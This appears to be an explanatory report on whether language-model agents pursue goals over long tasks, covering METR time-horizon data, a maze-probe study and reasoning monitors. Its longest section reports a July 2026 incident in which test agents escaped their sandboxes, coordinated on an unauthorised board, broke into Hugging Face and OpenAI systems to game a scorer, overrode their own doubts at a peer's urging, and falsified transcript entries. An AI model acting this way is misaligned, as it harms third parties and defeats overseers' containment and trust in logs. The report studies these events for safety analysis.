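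Safety rules are especially easy to lose. Suppose an agent's instructions forbid it to email customers, and emailing customers doesn't come up for several hours. A summary written to preserve progress on the task may omit the rule, and the agent may later email a customer even though its goal hasn't changed. In Altmann and Trafton's model of human memory, unused goals are forgotten in a similar way.

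Models do not always fail at long tasks through the steady accumulation of small errors that LeCun's formula implies. In Vending-Bench, models manage a simulated vending-machine business in runs that can exceed 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model went badly off course in some runs and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly related to how full the model's context window was.

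Nobody has yet worked out how much of an agent's ability on long tasks comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. Chen and colleagues consider this the most important open measurement problem in the field. Breaking a task down in more elaborate ways sometimes makes the results worse, but the same model can finish longer tasks with a better scaffold. An inspector who tests only the model could therefore badly underestimate what it can do inside an agent.

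### Reading the plan

If a model has to write its plan down, people can read the plan and stop the agent before it acts. This works only to the extent that the model needs the text to plan and the text is faithful, meaning that it reflects what determines the agent's actions.

The measurements suggest that current models need written text for long plans. But a few unwritten steps could be enough for a small harmful act, such as choosing which line of a program to sabotage. Future designs could also let models do more of their reasoning without words. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a rough measure of how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without putting it into words. The organisation wants AI companies to disclose how much of this reasoning their designs allow.

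Faithfulness is harder to establish. One test would be to change the York agent's notes to name the coach instead of the train. The notes guide the agent's choice if it then books the coach, but not if it still books the train. Booking the coach would still not show that the notes contain every reason for the choice. Some text, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, can improve a model's answers without showing how it reached them.

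Nobody will read 20 million tokens, so other programs will have to monitor most of the text. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which combining three different monitors improved detection 2.4 times as much as combining three copies of the same one. The monitors need a complete record, including the agent's notes and any instructions that the scaffold removed when it summarised the input.

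## What language-model agents have done on long tasks

The four-premise argument leads to a testable prediction. If an agent needs a planning module to pursue a goal over many steps, and language models have none, then agents built on language models should fail at long tasks.

### Measuring tasks in human hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Its main measure, explained in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an agent is expected to complete half the time.

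METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the agent's time horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. For a task that takes a person that long, t/h is 1, so the chance of success is 50% whatever the value of b. If b is 1, the chance is 80% for a task that takes a person 34 minutes and 20% for one that takes just over nine hours. These are averages over many tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, never completed another third, and completed the rest on some attempts.

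A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can keep working. Agents usually take much less time than people on the tasks they can do. METR also doesn't count many short jobs as one long task, so it treats solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who knows what has already failed can understand. Finishing such a task takes the kind of persistence that Soares had in mind.

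### From five hours to a working week

Time horizons grew quickly in 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long they would take a person. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

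METR published new figures on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), after adding much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. The two sets of figures are consistent, since two doublings in about seven months would raise a time horizon of 12 hours to 48.

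The rate of growth is more certain than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler, recalculated METR's earlier results with more allowance for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if the human times were off by as much as individual people differ, the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 40 hours could really be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

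Equal proportional increases in the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long people take, also don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

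METR's original tasks were mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program could check the results. Models do worse when success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new tests for AI systems and that its staff found none of the designs useful, though the newest models did better than those of a year earlier. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

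These weaknesses make it risky to infer that an agent could run any week-long project. The results still count against the prediction that language-model agents fail at long tasks, because even the low end of the Opus 4.6 interval is more than five hours of skilled human work. METR supplies the goal and a clear test of success, so its results show how well agents can pursue a given goal, but not which goals they would pursue in other circumstances.

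### Keys that open nothing

The February 2026 maze study by Arghal and colleagues was much smaller, but it examined the agent's internal state as well as its moves. The agent, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, saw the whole maze as text and chose one move at a time. The researchers compared its moves with the best ones found by a search program. They showed it the whole maze because language-model agents, including the most capable, did badly when they could see only part of one.

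Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping its start and goal, did not significantly change the agent's performance. The agent could also handle an intermediate goal. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run.

The agent needed the keys in those runs, but it was also drawn to them partly for their own sake, like the video-game agent that collected keys it had no use for. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another maze, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the agent collected the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal 71% of the time, compared with 76% in an identical maze with no key.

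These comparisons used only behaviour, which often can't explain a mistake. A wrong move might mean that the agent is heading for something else, has misread the maze, or can't work out the route. Arghal and colleagues therefore trained probes on the model's activations. The probes recovered a coarse map of the maze and several of the agent's upcoming moves. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with that map, so some of its errors may have been sensible moves on an inaccurate map.

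The probes also found more information about the layout and later moves in the model's activations before it reasoned in writing than afterwards, when the activations mostly concerned the next move. This suggests that the model had the beginnings of a plan before it wrote anything, but a probe can't establish that the model used the plan.

### The July 2026 incident

A few months later, and on a far larger scale, agents pursued an outcome that nobody had intended. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must break into software and retrieve hidden data as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around both restrictions, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and into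 parts of OpenAI's own research network.

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigate on its premises for six days. They published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, about 1,200 used an unauthorised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

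| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training begin leaving messages for one another |
| 8 July | An agent starts the main message board |
| 10 July | Agents start trying to get private data from Hugging Face |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July | Most agents on the board stop running, probably because of some outside process |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
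| 13–19 July | Agents break into more of OpenAI's own systems |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring raises an alert |

The attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, and the wider activity, from the first message on the main board to the alert, lasted 11 days. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face.

The agents were trying to pass their tests. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some of the tasks were impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Agents that were stuck looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about how the scorer worked. They were wrong about what it checked, and the attack did not improve their scores.

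The investigators had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. The classifiers judged that 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 sought to help other agents. The investigators had no time to check these classifications closely, and they warn that their AI assistants made errors and sometimes took the side of the agents they were analysing.

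The investigation had other limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the findings, and it set the period the investigators could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives that period as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say it began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. Their findings therefore cover little of the earlier activity in training or the later break-in at OpenAI.

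### Handing the work on

The agent that started the board had decided that its task was impossible, and it posted a request for help. About ten hours later, a new agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget appeared on the board. The first agent sent its notes to the new agent, reasoning that the new agent could "take over research".

The successor began assigning work to other agents, and many of them passed parts of that work on. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that began with the successor.

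The board also let agents run experiments that would have been useless to an agent working alone. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could never learn what happened afterwards. Agents arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after they had finished, and later agents built on it. Some agents recruited volunteers that were low on budget to run experiments that would probably ruin the volunteers' own chances of passing. One volunteer concluded "Sacrifice rational" after reasoning that it already had almost no chance of passing.

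Wijk and colleagues think the group of agents reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. They also find it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped, since agents overwrote one another's work and broke agreements to wait. By the time most of the agents stopped, they still had no general way to pass the impossible tasks.

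An agent could also set aside its doubts after a message from another agent. OpenAI describes an agent that held back from running code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised the harm it might do. Another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued. Some agents refused to take part, but of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

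### Was it long-horizon goal pursuit?

By this report's definition, the agents' behavior was goal-directed. Agents with many different tasks converged on the same outcome, a passing score. When one approach failed, they tried another, and they kept this up for days. One volunteer agent ran an experiment just before its own run ended. Only other agents could use the result, so the effort's horizon extended beyond that agent's run.

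Many agents had no clear account of how getting into Hugging Face would help them, and 44 of the 100 in the motive analysis were partly just exploring. With hundreds of agents trying things at once, some of their success probably came from their numbers rather than foresight. The incident is therefore stronger evidence of persistence than of long plans. The agents could still have been pursuing goals, as people do when they plan a day of errands and take opportunities as they notice them.

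### Whose goal was it?

Yann LeCun thinks the agents did what they were asked to do, and that the sandboxes, the isolated computers meant to contain them, were badly built. Alan Woodward, a computer security expert, says the agents did not run amok. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the incident a major warning, and OpenAI itself calls it a "warning shot".

There is good evidence that the agents' aim came from the evaluation. OpenAI describes their actions as a byproduct of their attempts to solve the tests, and neither it nor the investigators report that the agents were pursuing an unrelated goal. Woodward is therefore right that the agents did not run amok, if running amok means dropping the task for an unrelated goal. The conditions also encouraged the behaviour, because some tasks had no solution and OpenAI had turned off safeguards that it uses in its products. In later tests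 with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

LeCun's claim that the agents did what they were asked is harder to defend. They were told to use one particular weakness in one program, and that any other approach would fail. Agents often wrote that their actions were outside the task, and one noted that the user had authorised only the target server. In the transcripts they checked for this, the investigators found no agent that had concluded attacking Hugging Face was part of the task.

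The agents were therefore pursuing a passing score, which the task gave them a reason to seek, rather than the task as its designers had specified it. Training may have strengthened this tendency. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced it. This looks like goal misgeneralization, but the evidence doesn't show whether the model learned the goal in training or took it from the prompt.

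The agents also helped one another without being instructed to. OpenAI believes this behaviour spread from training in which it had deliberately let agents work together. It is unclear whether they had a goal of their own to help, because some agents may have treated messages from others as instructions. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

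LeCun and Cotra disagree mainly about what follows from the facts. Better sandboxes would have prevented this attack, as LeCun implies. But the agents were a danger to Hugging Face even though their aim came from a test, because they kept pursuing it by means they knew nobody had authorised.

### Was a planning module involved?

Nobody outside OpenAI can say for certain whether the main model had a planning module. OpenAI describes it as an internal research model that was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and went through reinforcement learning. OpenAI doesn't mention a planning module in its account of the incident, but this is only weak evidence that there wasn't one, because it removed some details about how it trained and used the model from the investigators' report. The investigators couldn't run the model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They worked from transcripts,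 which can't show how much planning took place in the model's activations.

The agents planned in writing. One considered an experiment on the scorer that might have ruined its own result. It estimated that the experiment would help in less than 5% of cases, put the risk at perhaps more than 20%, and decided against it. Many agents used the board as a shared notes file for their findings, assignments and requests to wait.

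The agent that took over the first agent's research was the closest thing to a central planner. It was an ordinary agent with an ordinary ExploitGym task, and it took on the role only after finding the board. Inspecting its model and scaffold beforehand would have revealed no component for directing hundreds of other agents.

Reading what the agents wrote might have stopped them. OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitors on these tests, but it says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident. The agents' records were also not entirely reliable, since about 7% of the transcripts that investigators examined contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently in small tests. In the cases the investigators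 saw, the agents wrote that they wanted to deceive the automatic scorer, not people, but the false entries could also have misled a person reading the transcript.
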